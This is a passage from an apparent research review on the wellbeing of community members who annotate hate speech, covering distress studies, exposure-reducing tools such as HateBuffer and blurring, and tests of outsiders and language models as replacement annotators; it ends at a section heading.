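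Annotators in a community project readily get feedback on the value of their work, because they can see the dataset take shape and often know the people it should help. They may find it harder to get support from colleagues, because many of them work alone at home.

In community-led work, however, the abuse targets the annotator's own group. None of the moderator surveys compares people who read attacks on their own group with people who read attacks on others. Women in the 2024 survey were more distressed than men, but misogynist content may not be the reason. Women report more distress in most populations, and the researchers did not ask who the content targeted.

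The closest measurement is still the rise in distress that Kim and colleagues recorded among the Korean testers. Their study had no comparison group or follow-up, so it can't show how much being the target added to their distress or whether anyone became ill.

In the study of moderators by Gauthier and colleagues, negative automatic thoughts were the strongest and most consistent predictor of PTSD and depression scores, including scores three months later. This suggests how lasting harm might develop. One such thought is "I feel like I am up against the world", which is very close to what a Korean tester said about the chatbot's replies. Hours of reading hostility towards one's own group could plausibly encourage thoughts like this. However, this thought counts as a sign of a gloomy outlook on the questionnaire. For someone from a persecuted group, it may accurately describe her week, so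 the same answer could mean different things in the two populations.

Annotators may also have lived through what they read about. Spence and DeMarco cite a review of legal professionals who worked with traumatised clients, in which secondary trauma was associated with a personal history of trauma and with higher exposure. Lawyers meet their clients and annotators do not, but the finding is a reason to expect more secondary trauma among annotators recruited for their first-hand experience. Two annotators with the same workload may therefore face quite different risks.

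These differences do not simply offset one another, and nobody has measured how large each one is. The 53.0% of moderators above the clinical cut-off for distress, the 25.9% (or 47.8%) above the cut-off for PTSD, and the 81% with severe PTSD in the Kenyan reports therefore cannot be applied to community annotators. The PTSD rates are the least applicable, because hateful insults often fall outside the diagnosis's definition of trauma, and unpaid reading on a screen may as well. An annotator could be badly affected without fitting the diagnosis, so a low PTSD rate would not show that a project was safe.

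The links between distress and daily exposure, guilt about breaks and lack of support are more useful, but only as hypotheses. They give an organiser reason to spread the work out and keep annotators in touch with one another. Both steps are cheap and unlikely to do harm, but the links do not show how much distress they would prevent.

### What a proper study would measure

The main weakness of the moderator surveys is that they began after people had started the job. A study of community annotators should take its first measurement before they see any of the material, including the training examples. It should use established questionnaires for general distress and depression, so that the scores can be compared with those of other groups. It should also ask about past trauma and current abuse outside the project, since annotators may be harassed online during the same period. Questions about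 past trauma should be optional and brief, because answering them can be upsetting.

During the project, the labelling software can record most of the exposure without extra work for the annotators: how many items each person read, how long they spent reading, how many items they judged abusive and how many they skipped. Annotators would add short ratings of how they felt and say whether an item had targeted them personally or brought back a memory. Organisers should not see individual answers, because an annotator who fears losing paid work or disappointing a friend has reason to report that she is fine.

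Participants, including those who had left, would receive the questionnaires again at the end and three months later. A clinician would interview everyone above the cut-offs and some of those below, because the five high scores and one diagnosis among the US moderators show how much questionnaire and interview results can differ. Distress questionnaires can also reveal an emergency. The CORE-10 includes a question about risk to oneself, so a group that uses it needs someone qualified to respond promptly.

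Before-and-after scores are not enough on their own, since a hostile election campaign could raise everybody's distress while a project was running. Separating the causes takes four groups, with distress measured as the change from each person's own starting score:

extra effect of being the target = (A − B) − (C − D)

The effect of reading the abuse on members of the group is the average change among community annotators who read abuse of their group, minus the average change among those who label harmless text. Subtracting the same difference for outsiders removes the part of the effect that anybody would feel.

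The full design would need about 125 people in each of its four groups, or 500 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting an extra effect of half a standard deviation at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing only A with B would take about 63 people per group, or 126 in total, and would show whether the work harms the people doing it, which matters more to an organiser. Even that is too many for a single small project; Uli finished with 16 annotators. Several projects could reach that number together if they used the same questionnaires at the same points, randomly assigned people to label either the abuse or harmless text first, and pooled the results.

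## Experiments on reducing annotators' exposure to harmful content

A project can try to protect annotators by changing what they see, for instance by blurring images or replacing slurs with milder words. Researchers have tested both methods, mostly on content moderators or people paid to act as moderators briefly. None of the experiments below selected participants for belonging to the group the content attacked, so they are only indirect evidence about community annotators.

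### Blurred and grey images

*Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, 2019) reports an experiment that altered the images in the queues of working moderators at Google. The moderators reviewed the original images for two weeks, then 76 of them reviewed greyscale images and 37 reviewed blurred ones for another two weeks. Greyscale raised positive mood, while blurring lowered it and irritated people. Neither changed negative mood. Everyone saw the originals first and could tell when the images changed, so some of greyscale's benefit may have come from expecting it to help.

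Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, tested image blurs that annotators could adjust. They paid workers on Mechanical Turk to sort nine images each into categories such as sexual, violent and safe. Some workers saw the originals and some saw images with a fixed blur. Others started with a strong blur that they could reduce with a slider, or lift from a small area by clicking on it or holding the mouse over it. A moderate fixed blur lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points, and a strong one lowered it by about 27. Workers with adjustable blurs did not differ significantly in accuracy or speed from those who saw the originals.

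The effects on wellbeing were less consistent. The mouse-over version significantly reduced emotional exhaustion and the slider significantly raised positive mood, but negative mood barely differed between groups and comfort did not differ significantly. Clicking may even have been worse than no blur. In that group, 51% said the work would leave them emotionally drained, compared with 40% of those who saw the originals and 18% of the mouse-over group. Participants made these predictions about the job after viewing only nine images.

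In *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023), blurring reduced viewers' negative feelings by 26% on average but made the images much harder to interpret. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2024) compared six techniques for video in *Exploring Intervention Techniques to Alleviate Negative Emotions*. Negative emotions fell significantly when a filter turned the footage into a cartoon, or when pleasant videos interrupted the work.

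More recent results are less encouraging. McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence of protection*, cite work from their own laboratory in which blurring and greyscale failed to prevent harm. The researchers randomly assigned 309 people to see blurred, greyscale or unaltered images in a simulated moderation task, and found no difference in anxiety, mood or intrusive memories. People who saw blurred images reported trying hard to imagine the missing details. In a follow-up that let people choose, about 70% chose the unaltered images.

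### HateBuffer: changing the words

Blurring makes text unreadable, so text needs a different treatment. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that puts a grey box over the name of the targeted group and replaces offensive phrases with milder ones. In a comment that blamed women for Korea's "downfall", the tool hid "women" and changed "downfall" to "embarrassing moment". Moderators could click to see the original words.

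The researchers tested it on 80 Korean speakers with an average age of 24, of whom 11 had worked or volunteered as moderators. They divided the participants into four groups of 20, balanced for age, gender and sensitivity to hate speech. All participants judged the same 100 news comments, half of them hateful, for a fictional news site, deciding whether to keep or delete each comment and rating its severity from 1 to 5. The control group read the original words, with the targets highlighted and the offensive phrases underlined. A second group read comments with hidden targets, a third read softened wording, and the fourth had the full tool, including the option to reveal the originals.

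| Measure | Original text | Target hidden | Wording softened | Full tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood before and after (−24 to +24) | 12.00, 1.95 | 10.65, 2.70 | 10.35, 0.20 | 10.35, −0.30 |
| Fatigue before and after (−28 to +54) | 2.60, 9.05 | 2.25, 6.20 | 2.80, 8.35 | 3.75, 10.50 |
| Average severity rating of the hateful comments | 3.94 | 3.56 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Correct decisions | 79% | 75% | 80% | 79% |
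| Hateful comments deleted | 62% | 54% | 67% | 71% |
| Minutes taken | 18.1 | 18.1 | 26.1 | 25.2 |

Mood fell and fatigue rose in every group. Afterwards, the groups did not differ significantly in mood (p = .477) or fatigue (p = .447), so the tool did not have the effect its designers had hoped for. Accuracy did not differ significantly either. Park and colleagues describe a slight increase in the share of hateful comments deleted, but a difference at least that large would occur about one time in six if the tool had no effect (p = .173).

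All three groups that read altered comments rated them as significantly less severe than the control group did, and the two groups with softened wording took significantly longer, by about 40%.

Participants' opinions of the tool were more favourable than their mood scores. Fifteen of the 20 people who read softened wording said it protected their wellbeing, as did nine of the 20 who read comments with hidden targets. The option to reveal the original phrases was less popular, with seven people in favour and 11 against. In interviews, some people said the altered text distanced them from the writers' opinions or gave them time to prepare before they looked at the original.

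Park and colleagues suggest that the extra minutes and the effort of guessing the original words cancelled out the benefit of milder language. They also note that about 20 minutes may be too short for any protection to show. Both explanations are plausible, and the guessing resembles what people did with blurred images. Participants may also have been kind about a tool they had just tried. Each person judged only one version of the comments, so they had little to compare it with.

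The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. With 20 people in each group, a comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which is very large. The group for whom the target was hidden had the smallest drop in mood and the smallest rise in fatigue, which could be a modest benefit or chance. That group also deleted the fewest hateful comments, and half of its members said hiding the target did not help them do the task.

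### When the wording is the evidence

Suppose wheelchair users are labelling posts about disabled people, and one (invented) post under a concert listing reads "Of course the wheelies want the front row again." If the software hides "the wheelies", the complaint could just as well be about season-ticket holders. If it changes the word to "wheelchair users", the post becomes a grumble about seating. The annotator has to judge whether "wheelies" is an insult, a nickname wheelchair users use among themselves, or either one depending on who is writing, and she can't do this from either altered version. If she clicks to see the original, she is exposed to it anyway and has spent longer on the post.

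In the experiment, hiding the target of a comment sometimes also hid the offence, because the target's name was itself a slur, as with "Feminazi". When people in the groups with hidden targets or softened wording reviewed their decisions, they found comments of this kind that they wished they had deleted.

In a project about a single group, hiding the target would not protect the annotator, because someone reading survey answers about antisemitism knows who the target is even when a grey box covers it. Softening the text causes a different problem when the annotator has to extract a harm predicate, because the milder phrase would go into the benchmark and into every test pair built from it.

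The lower severity ratings are also a problem for fairness work, where severity can be part of the data, as it was when respondents rated the offensiveness of the new Dutch stereotypes. A tool that lowers ratings by about a third of a point on a five-point scale would make the abuse look milder than it is. Ratings were lower even in the group that could reveal the originals. This may matter less in moderation, when the decision to keep or delete a comment would be the same whether it seemed moderately or extremely hateful.

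Someone also has to find the offensive words before software can cover them. Park and colleagues took their comments from a dataset people had already labelled. Two of the researchers then reviewed 600 comments to choose the 100, and picked three paraphrases for each from suggestions by the language model GPT-4o. A working system would also need a model to find the insults, and community projects often exist because models miss them. Some upsetting material contains nothing to soften. Das and colleagues cite the Linguistic Data Consortium, which produces language datasets, as reporting that labelling news articles for a fairly harmless task gave people nightmares.

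Letting annotators click to reveal the original text preserves the information, but people who feel responsible for the result will use the option often. Half of the interviewees who had the full tool said they frequently revealed the original because they could not judge the altered comments reliably. One checked everything because he saw the decision as his job. Another found it less stressful not to look and revealed only two original phrases. Community annotators with a strong sense of duty seem more likely to behave like the man who checked everything.

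Kirk, Birhane and colleagues (2022) had already warned in *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research* that masking harmful words might constrain annotation. They suggest using altered text for programming instead, so that programmers build and test their software on dummy data and load the real posts only at the end. A community project could do the same for anyone who handles the files without having to judge their content, but this would not reduce annotators' exposure.

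### Pleasant images, training and counselling

Other measures leave the material unchanged and try to help the reader cope. For *Awe versus Aww*, Cook, Cai and Wohn (2022) asked more than 300 experienced moderators to judge 200 invented text posts, and added pictures of baby animals or grand landscapes to their breaks. They concluded that negative emotions built up over a career probably cancelled out most of the pictures' effect. The longer people had been moderators, the worse they felt. McDonough and colleagues describe the result more bluntly, as an increase in stress and emotional distress.

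This conflicts with the finding that pleasant videos helped people who were labelling footage of car accidents. The results may differ because of the material or the participants' experience. The study of text is more relevant to a project that labels text.

McDonough and colleagues tested whether it helps to imagine bulletproof glass between oneself and the screen, as guides for journalists advise. They randomly assigned 202 online workers to judge 32 images with or without this instruction, and reminded the instructed group three times. Over the next five minutes, the instructed group reported an average of 9.42 intrusive memories of the images and the other group 9.89. Anxiety and mood did not differ either. The data on intrusive memories were about six times more likely if the technique had no effect than if it had one, which is stronger evidence against it than a non-significant result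 alone.

The evidence on longer training is thinner. McDonough and colleagues summarise a study by Steiger and others of a three-month resilience programme for moderators. Burnout and secondary traumatic stress stayed stable, while resilience and satisfaction with helping others fell slightly but remained in the normal range. The programme may have had no effect, or it may have stopped people from getting worse, and comparing scores from before and after cannot show which. The effect of ALTO's trauma training is also unclear because all its annotators received it.

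Counselling has more enthusiastic supporters. Middlesex University announced in *New MDX study reveals impact of moderating harmful online content* (2025) that a dedicated wellbeing service had made "a real difference" to moderators' mental health. The announcement was based on a survey by Spence and DeMarco, which questioned people once and did not assign anyone to the service, so it could not measure an improvement. Counselling may well help someone who is already distressed, but that would not show that it prevents distress across a workforce.

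### Limits, skipping, shared work and warnings

Kirk and colleagues advise teams to explain the risks before work starts, check in regularly, limit exposure, arrange psychological support and debrief annotators at the end. These recommendations are not based on trials. Kirk and colleagues also acknowledge that they are well-resourced researchers at Western institutions and so could not claim to have centred the views of underpaid annotators. Their advice is sensible, but it leaves organisers to work out the details, some of which affect the labels as well as the annotators.

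A daily limit shortens each session without changing the total exposure. Park and colleagues mention a standard recommendation of a 7.5-minute break after 50 minutes, but the study they cite was of ordinary computer work. If the link between daily exposure and distress in the moderator surveys is causal, whole days off might help more than shorter daily sessions. The Uli plan's 26 hours of labelling over 22 weeks come to about 70 minutes a week, which an annotator could do in two sittings.

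Opt-outs can bias the labels. If the annotators most hurt by a post skip it, the remaining labels come from people who found it easier to bear, and the post may look milder than it is. Organisers can reduce this bias by recording "too upsetting to label" as a separate answer. They should also pay for skipped items, since annotators paid per item otherwise lose money by protecting themselves.

Rotation moves people between reading abuse and other jobs, such as recruiting respondents or correcting grammar. It lowers each person's exposure only if somebody else takes over the reading. Doubling the annotators in the Uli plan from 16 to 32 would cut each person's labelling from 2,100 posts to 1,050. Everyone would still read 300 posts in training, so each person's total would fall from 2,400 posts to 1,350, or by 44%. Training the 16 new annotators would add 4,800 readings to the project's total.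 The effect on distress is harder to predict than the effect on exposure.

Paired work gives annotators company, but if two people discuss a post before labelling it, their labels aren't independent and inter-annotator agreement will look higher than it really is. They can avoid this by labelling separately and talking afterwards. If the plan already calls for two labels per post, working this way doesn't give annotators any more posts to read.

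Kirk and colleagues use "debriefing" to mean an open discussion of what the team learned and what it should change. This discussion comes too late to prevent harm in the current project, so the regular check-ins matter more. Kirk and colleagues recommend both anonymous and individual ways to give feedback, which suits annotators who would not complain in front of friends. Annotators should be able to take part without having to describe the worst thing they read.

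Content warnings are the most familiar of these measures, but experiments suggest that they don't make the content less upsetting. PsyPost's *Instagram's content warning screens may increase anxiety, study finds* reports three studies by Takarangi, Bridgland and Simister at Flinders University. The screens that Instagram puts over sensitive posts made people more anxious, whether or not the content followed, and did not lessen their reaction to it. Two of these researchers also worked on the bulletproof-glass study, so much of the negative evidence comes from one laboratory. This evidence also concerns brief exposure, not months of annotation.

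Kirk and colleagues accept that warnings can sometimes reinforce harm but think the benefits of openness probably outweigh this. For annotation, the main benefit is informed consent, which a detailed warning before people sign up makes possible. Repeating the warning before each of 2,100 posts would add little information and might cause brief dread each time.

Ethics review could make some of this advice mandatory. Zaghouani (2026), in *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up*, proposes that, before annotation begins, language projects on mental health get ethics approval that covers annotators' wellbeing. Volunteer groups often have no ethics board, but they can still write down their rules on skipping, breaks and support, and have someone outside the project read them.

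### Ranking the measures

The table ranks the measures by the strength of the evidence that they reduce distress, strongest first. The costs are rough estimates of what each measure would add to the Uli-sized budget, at $15 an hour.

| Measure | Evidence that it reduces distress | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable blur or greyscale | Mixed experiments, for images only | Software |
| Days off and a low weekly total | Moderator surveys link daily exposure to distress | $120 for each extra week of coordination |
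| Regular group conversations | Moderator surveys link supportive colleagues to less distress | $1,200 |
| More annotators | Certain to reduce reading per person, with an unknown effect on distress | $1,620 to train 16 more people |
| Paid skipping | Reasoning and expert advice | $315 if people skip 5% of posts |
| Resilience training or counselling | No improvement in a before-and-after study of training, and unclear survey results on counselling | $3,600 for counselling |
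| Softened wording | No significant effect on mood or fatigue in a small experiment | About $2,800 in extra time, plus software |
| Warnings on each item | More anxiety and no relief in three studies | Almost nothing |
| Imagined glass | No effect in a randomised experiment | Nothing |

The evidence is weak even near the top of the table. Image filters rank first because they have some positive experimental results, but they don't help annotators who label posts or survey answers. The figure for softened wording assumes that annotators would take 44% longer, as they did in the HateBuffer experiment. If a project paid by the post, annotators would not be paid for that extra time.

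For a text project with no money, days off and free skipping are the best place to start, because they require neither software nor an outside professional. Group conversations would come next and would take about 80 hours of volunteers' time. Counselling is low in the table because there is little evidence that it works as prevention, but an annotator in crisis still needs help. Kirk and colleagues suggest referring people to campus services or free public resources when a team can't afford its own counsellor. Volunteers outside a university have only the free public resources, so the organisers should find a suitable service before anyone starts reading.

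## Experiments on replacing community annotators with outsiders or language models

Even when annotators can skip items, take breaks and share the work, members of the targeted group still have to read the abuse. A project could instead give the annotation to people outside the group, but this would shift the burden to them. A language model could spare people the reading if nobody had to check its work.

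### How far outsiders' labels differ

In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and colleagues had three groups of Americans rate the same 25,500 news comments. One group identified as African American, another as LGBTQ and the third as neither. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people and the rest mentioned neither. Five people from each group rated each comment for toxicity, defined as rudeness or disrespect likely to make people leave a discussion, and for insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity.

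The groups differed less than the case for community annotators might suggest. The outsiders' odds of rating a comment as toxic were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ raters. If the LGBTQ raters had called 10% of comments toxic, the outsiders would have called about 9.6% toxic. The outsiders and the African American raters did not differ significantly on toxicity. The gap was wider for threats, where the outsiders' odds were 0.714 times those of the African American raters. The outsiders were slightly more likely than the African American raters to rate a comment as an insult.

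Groups with similar average ratings can still disagree about particular comments. For about 12% of comments, the outsiders' average toxicity rating differed from the African American group's by at least one point on a four-point scale, and the figure for the LGBTQ group was almost the same. The outsiders' rating was higher about as often as it was lower. Some of these differences must be due to chance, because two sets of five people from the same group would also sometimes differ by a point. Measuring how often that happens would show how much of the 12% comes from identity.

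The design may also have made the groups more alike. A recruitment company gave candidates 50 screening questions about toxicity, explained their mistakes and picked the most accurate people. Those people probably shared the researchers' view of what counts as toxic. To limit raters' exposure to toxic comments, the researchers drew only 30% of the comments from those an automatic detector scored as likely to be toxic. The groups could differ more on a dataset like Uli, whose team chose many posts that were hard to classify with existing models.

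In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) trained a model to predict how individual people would rate a comment's offensiveness on a five-point scale. Without information about the raters, its predictions of the average rating by members of the targeted group were off by 0.76 points. Adding the raters' demographic details and their answers to a short survey reduced the error to 0.59. The improvement shows that who is rating matters, although it does not measure how much groups differ.

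Identity was also only a rough guide to how someone would rate. Fleisig and colleagues tested each piece of information about the raters separately and found that whether a person thought toxic posts were a problem was the most useful for predicting their ratings, with race a close second. Knowing only whether someone was LGBT gave worse predictions than using the text alone. An outsider who takes online abuse seriously may therefore agree with the targeted group more often than some of its own members do.

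### AXLE: prompting annotators to use their experience

Recruiting someone for their experience does not guarantee that they use it when they label. For *Activating the Annotator* (October 2026), Munir and colleagues built AXLE, a procedure meant to bring that experience to mind before the labelling starts. It works as follows:

1. The annotator reads a short description of a public dispute, such as a town meeting about housing for undocumented migrants.
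2. A language model asks up to five questions about the annotator's own connection to the subject. It tries to cover matters such as upbringing, language, class, race, gender and disability without naming them as a list.
3. The model turns the conversation into a first-person account, which the annotator reviews and can reopen while labelling.
4. The annotator labels ten posts for harm on a scale from 1 to 5, gives at least 50 words of reasons for each, and rates how relevant their own identity or experience felt.

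A control group labelled the same posts without the first three steps. The study used 104 annotators and 30 synthetic posts, ten each on immigration, religion and gender. Each annotator worked on one subject. The researchers wanted posts that looked like ordinary opinion but that someone with experience of the targeted group might read differently, such as "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable."

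Half of the annotators had relevant experience according to their profiles on the recruitment platform, and half did not. The averages for the four groups were:

| Annotators | Conversation first? | Felt relevance (1–5) | Harm rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With relevant experience | Yes | 3.51 | 3.16 |
| With relevant experience | No | 3.20 | 2.88 |
| Without it | Yes | 3.19 | 3.08 |
| Without it | No | 2.68 | 2.68 |

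People recruited for their experience found the posts more relevant to themselves (3.38 against 2.97), but their harm ratings did not differ significantly from the other group's (p = .61). This is surprising, because the researchers had chosen posts on which experience should matter most, but it is weak evidence that outsiders can replace community annotators. With 52 people in each group, a difference had to be at least about 0.55 standard deviations for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The recruitment was also crude. A heterosexual woman counted as having relevant experience for a post about whether there are only two genders, and seven people in the "inexperienced" group said they had direct experience of their subject.

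The conversation had a clearer effect, raising the average harm rating from 2.78 to 3.12 (p = .029). Outsiders who had the conversation gave higher ratings than insiders who had not, but this does not mean that they saw the same harm. In a sample of the written reasons, the researchers found that outsiders drew on whatever experience they had, such as class or regional upbringing when judging the posts about gender.

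Agreement between annotators, already close to chance, fell from 0.111 to 0.066. The fall came from the posts on religion and gender. On the immigration posts, which more than half of the annotators worked on, agreement rose slightly, from 0.082 to 0.096. Munir and colleagues count the overall fall as a success because they want to record the different ways people read a post. Both levels of agreement are too low for a project that needs one label per post.

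Some of the rise in harm ratings may be a demand effect, meaning that participants gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Someone who has just discussed their background with a chatbot can guess that the study is about hidden harm. Munir and colleagues argue that the wider spread of answers counts against this, since a shared hint should make answers more alike. But answers would also spread out if only some people took the hint. A control group that had an equally long conversation about something unrelated would help settle the question. The chatbot may also have influenced people in other ways, since five of the 12 first-person accounts that the researchers checked added to or distorted what the annotator had said.

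AXLE added about 11 minutes to each person's non-labelling time, which would cost only about $43 for Uli's 16 annotators at $15 an hour. The emotional burden is harder to judge because the researchers did not measure distress. Several participants disclosed discrimination, insecure immigration status or religious hostility. Under the published instructions, the chatbot must ask for a specific memory whenever an answer runs to 12 words or fewer. Munir and colleagues say they did not press people in this way on sensitive subjects, but the instructions contain no exception for those subjects. A person may give a short answer because the memory is painful, so a community project that tried AXLE would need a visible way to decline a question.

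### The GPT-3.5 extraction test

The experiments above all concern labels for finished posts. Felkner and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on a different task, extracting harm predicates from survey answers, for both WinoQueer and WinoSemitism.

They gave the model one survey answer at a time and asked for a stereotype that would complete a sentence such as "All lesbians …". If a human had found three predicates in an answer, they prompted the model three times, each time listing what it had already produced. This made the task easier than it would be in practice, where nobody would know the right number in advance. The researchers then read every output and classified it. For WinoQueer, the results were:

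| Output | Share |
|---|---|
| Correct and ready to use | 38% |
| Right meaning, but needing grammatical correction | 22% |
| A stereotype absent from the survey answer | 31% |
| The opposite of what the respondent wrote | 6% |
| Other errors | 3% |

About 60% of the outputs had the right meaning. The invented stereotypes were hard to spot because they were plausible. The model repeated a few stock phrases, such as "are promiscuous" for LGBTQ+ people and "are greedy" for Jews, which are real stereotypes but were not in the respondent's answer. For WinoSemitism, nearly 20% of outputs were invented. Other outputs omitted essential information, shortening a claim that Jews control the US government to "Jews control".

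Reversals were rarer but worse. When lesbian respondents described men catcalling them, the resulting benchmark sentence was "Lesbians catcall others", which turns the victims into the perpetrators. The reversal rate for lesbian respondents was 29%, but the published percentages imply that this was five of 17 outputs, so the true rate could be much lower or higher. Each predicate goes into about 250 test pairs, so even five reversals affect many pairs.

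Felkner and colleagues then built two complete benchmarks, GPT-WinoQueer and GPT-WinoSemitism, from the model's predicates and ran the same 20 language models on the human-made and model-made versions. If both versions measured the same thing, a model that scored high on one should score high on the other. Scores on one version explained only 14% of the variation in the other for WinoQueer (R² = 0.14) but 73% for WinoSemitism, perhaps because antisemitic stereotypes are more uniform and the model's stock phrases were closer to what people had reported.

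The researchers did not have a second person extract predicates from the same answers, so it is unknown how closely two human-made benchmarks would agree. Two careful annotators might choose different phrases and get somewhat different scores. But they would not often report a victim as an attacker, so ordinary differences between annotators would not explain the worst errors.

The experiment also did little to reduce anyone's exposure, because somebody has to read the respondent's account to tell an invented stereotype from a reported one. Felkner and colleagues did this to grade the model, but a project that used GPT-3.5 for actual annotation would have to do the same or accept that over a third of the model's predicates were wrong.

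### Newer models and simulated group members

GPT-3.5 is long obsolete. Errors such as mixing up a victim and an attacker, or returning half a phrase, come from poor reading comprehension, which is far better in the models of late 2026. The 2024 figures therefore can't be used to estimate how well a current model would extract predicates. The data and code are public, so rerunning the experiment would cost little, although people would again have to check the results against the survey answers.

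Tests of later models mostly concern labels, and their results are mixed. *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha, 2024) compared models with 130 disabled people on 200 social media comments, of which 175 were ableist. Versions of GPT-4, Gemini and Claude rated the comments as less toxic than the disabled raters did. GPT-4 and Claude also overrated ableism, especially in harmless comments, so making them more sensitive overall would not have fixed the problem. A separate group of 40 disabled people found the models' explanations generic, clinical and judgmental.

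In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) got a more favourable result with GPT-4o. They asked 110 disabled people to mark ableist wording in short stories, explain the problem and suggest a correction. More than 100 other disabled people then compared these annotations with GPT-4o's. These evaluators agreed with both equally but preferred GPT-4o's, which they found more consistent and accessible. They still valued the emotional depth and cultural grounding of the human annotations.

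The comparison favoured the model in some respects. GPT-4o had written the stories, and the human annotations combined the work of several people, which makes a consistent style harder. The human annotators also had instructions to use the objective tone of a spell checker and leave out personal examples, which removed much of what lived experience could have added. Still, the readers, who were members of the group in question, did not find the model's judgements less acceptable than their peers'.

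Models do worse in languages with less training data. Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, tested 17 models on 5,000 Bangla comments. Even fairly large models often scored below 45% on F1, a measure that combines how many of a model's labels are right with how many of the true labels it finds. Some of the trouble may come from the labels, since "offensive", "harmful" and "harassment" overlap. But the models' answers also changed with small changes in the instructions' wording, and larger models were not reliably better. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact scores are out of date, but communities that write in Bangla or the languages of AfriHate still have more reason than English speakers to test a model on their own posts before relying on it.

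Some researchers try to get a group's point of view by telling a language model to respond as a member of that group. *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025) describes a method that has a simulated Muslim and a simulated Catholic label the same hate speech against Muslims. The simpler version states only the persona's identity, while the fuller version adds background on the group from Wikipedia. This background may help a model recognise a reference, but it doesn't include the recent experiences of individual members.

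Hasan and colleagues used such personas to test for bias. They changed only the annotator's stated identity, for instance from male to female, and treated any change in the label as bias. By that standard, a good annotator gives the same label whatever identity it is assigned. Researchers who simulate group members want the label to change with identity, because real people's labels do. In both cases, researchers can't tell whether the labels are accurate until they compare them with labels from actual members of the group. Munir and colleagues cite earlier studies in which personas reproduced only a small part of the variation between real annotators, and they warn in their review of annotation research, *The Consensus Trap*, that simulated perspectives can become caricatures.

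### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test for deciding whether a particular model is good enough to replace human annotators. It measures whether the model agrees with the other annotators about as well as each human does, and needs at least three human annotators and about 50 to 100 items.

In an invented example, Asha, Bea and Carmen each label 100 posts as abusive or harmless, and so does a model. Comparing the model with Asha means checking which of the two agrees better with Bea and Carmen on each post. If all three women label a post "abusive" and the model labels it "harmless", Asha wins that post. If Bea and Carmen disagree with each other, the post is a tie. Overall, Asha wins 12 posts, the model wins eight and 80 are ties.

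The model then did at least as well as Asha on 88 posts, and she did at least as well as the model on 92. The test subtracts an allowance, ε, from the human's share, because a human costs more:

the model beats Asha if 0.88 is significantly greater than 0.92 − ε

Calderon and colleagues recommend an ε of 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled and 0.1 when they are crowdworkers. With 0.2, the model has to beat 0.72 and does (p < .001). With 0.1, it has to beat 0.82, and the difference is no longer significant (p = .09). The procedure is then repeated for Bea and Carmen, with a correction for multiple tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the panel, here two of the three annotators.

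The test would require three people to read 100 posts each, for a total of 300 readings, compared with 33,600 in the Uli plan. At 45 seconds a reading, it would take less than four hours of paid time. If the model passed, a community project could spare its annotators nearly all the remaining readings.

However, the test suits this kind of work badly in some respects. The allowance is largest for experts, because their time is expensive, so treating community annotators as the experts they are makes them easier to replace. In the example, the model was worse than Asha and could still count as beating her. Calderon and colleagues let researchers choose a different ε if they can justify it, for instance by the consequences of mistakes. A project could set it close to zero for posts where a wrong label would do real harm.

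A bigger problem is that the test rewards agreement with the majority. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with fixed categories, the ideal model always predicts the panel's majority vote. Suppose Asha is a trans woman, Bea and Carmen are not, and some posts contain an insult that only trans women would recognise. Asha marks those posts as abusive and the others don't. A model that also misses the insult will do better than Asha on every one of those posts, so her knowledge lowers her score.

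When annotators disagree a lot, the model usually fails, which at least errs on the side of keeping human annotators. Agreement was low on one of Uli's English questions, so even a good model might well fail there. Calderon and colleagues themselves call for other methods when a task is inherently subjective.

The test was tried on ten datasets, including one in which four experts assessed the emotional support that chatbots gave queer young people. Two of the six models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, passed overall. Every model passed when judging whether a reply was sensitive, but all failed on four of the ten aspects, often those that required more emotional intelligence or knowledge of context. A single overall result would have hidden these differences, so a project should run the test separately for each question it asks its annotators.

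### Letting a model read first

Projects can also divide the task between a model and people, most commonly by having the model draft labels and people check them. *The Consensus Trap* reports that these checkers are prone to anchoring, meaning they tend to confirm a plausible suggestion because disagreeing takes more effort. The stereotypes GPT-3.5 invented were plausible suggestions of this kind. Checkers can guard against anchoring by recording their own judgement before they see the model's, but then they have to read and label everything themselves, as they would without the model.

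Model predictions can also be used to choose which items people read. Fleisig and colleagues suggest using predicted ratings to flag posts on which the targeted group probably disagrees with the majority, and then asking members of that group about those posts. This would focus the annotators' limited time on posts where their ratings change the result. It might also leave them with the most ambiguous and personal material, a problem that active learning also raises. The predictions were among the least accurate for transgender annotators, so posts that matter to them could be missed. The model also has to be trained on ratings from members of the group, so some of them must still do the reading first.

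Letting a model extract all the predicates from survey answers and having people audit a random sample would cut exposure. Suppose that the WinoQueer survey produced the full 1,180 answers. An auditor who read 100 of them and found no errors could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 3%. That would spare people more than nine-tenths of the accounts. It could still leave about five bad predicates out of 182, which would affect some 1,250 test pairs. A project might accept that risk for a rough measure of bias, but not for a published claim about one small group.

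A purely random sample could also miss errors that fall mainly on one part of the community, as GPT-3.5's reversals did. Because only 17 predicates came from lesbian respondents, an auditor would do better to read all of those answers and sample from the larger groups. The person who reads them should volunteer and be free to stop, since an audit leaves one or two people to read accounts that a team would otherwise have shared.

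Language models can take over other tasks with little risk, such as correcting the grammar of predicates that people have extracted, finding duplicates and putting the phrases into templates. This saves annotators hours but hardly reduces their distress, because they have already read the answers by then.

### Whether a model can speak for a community

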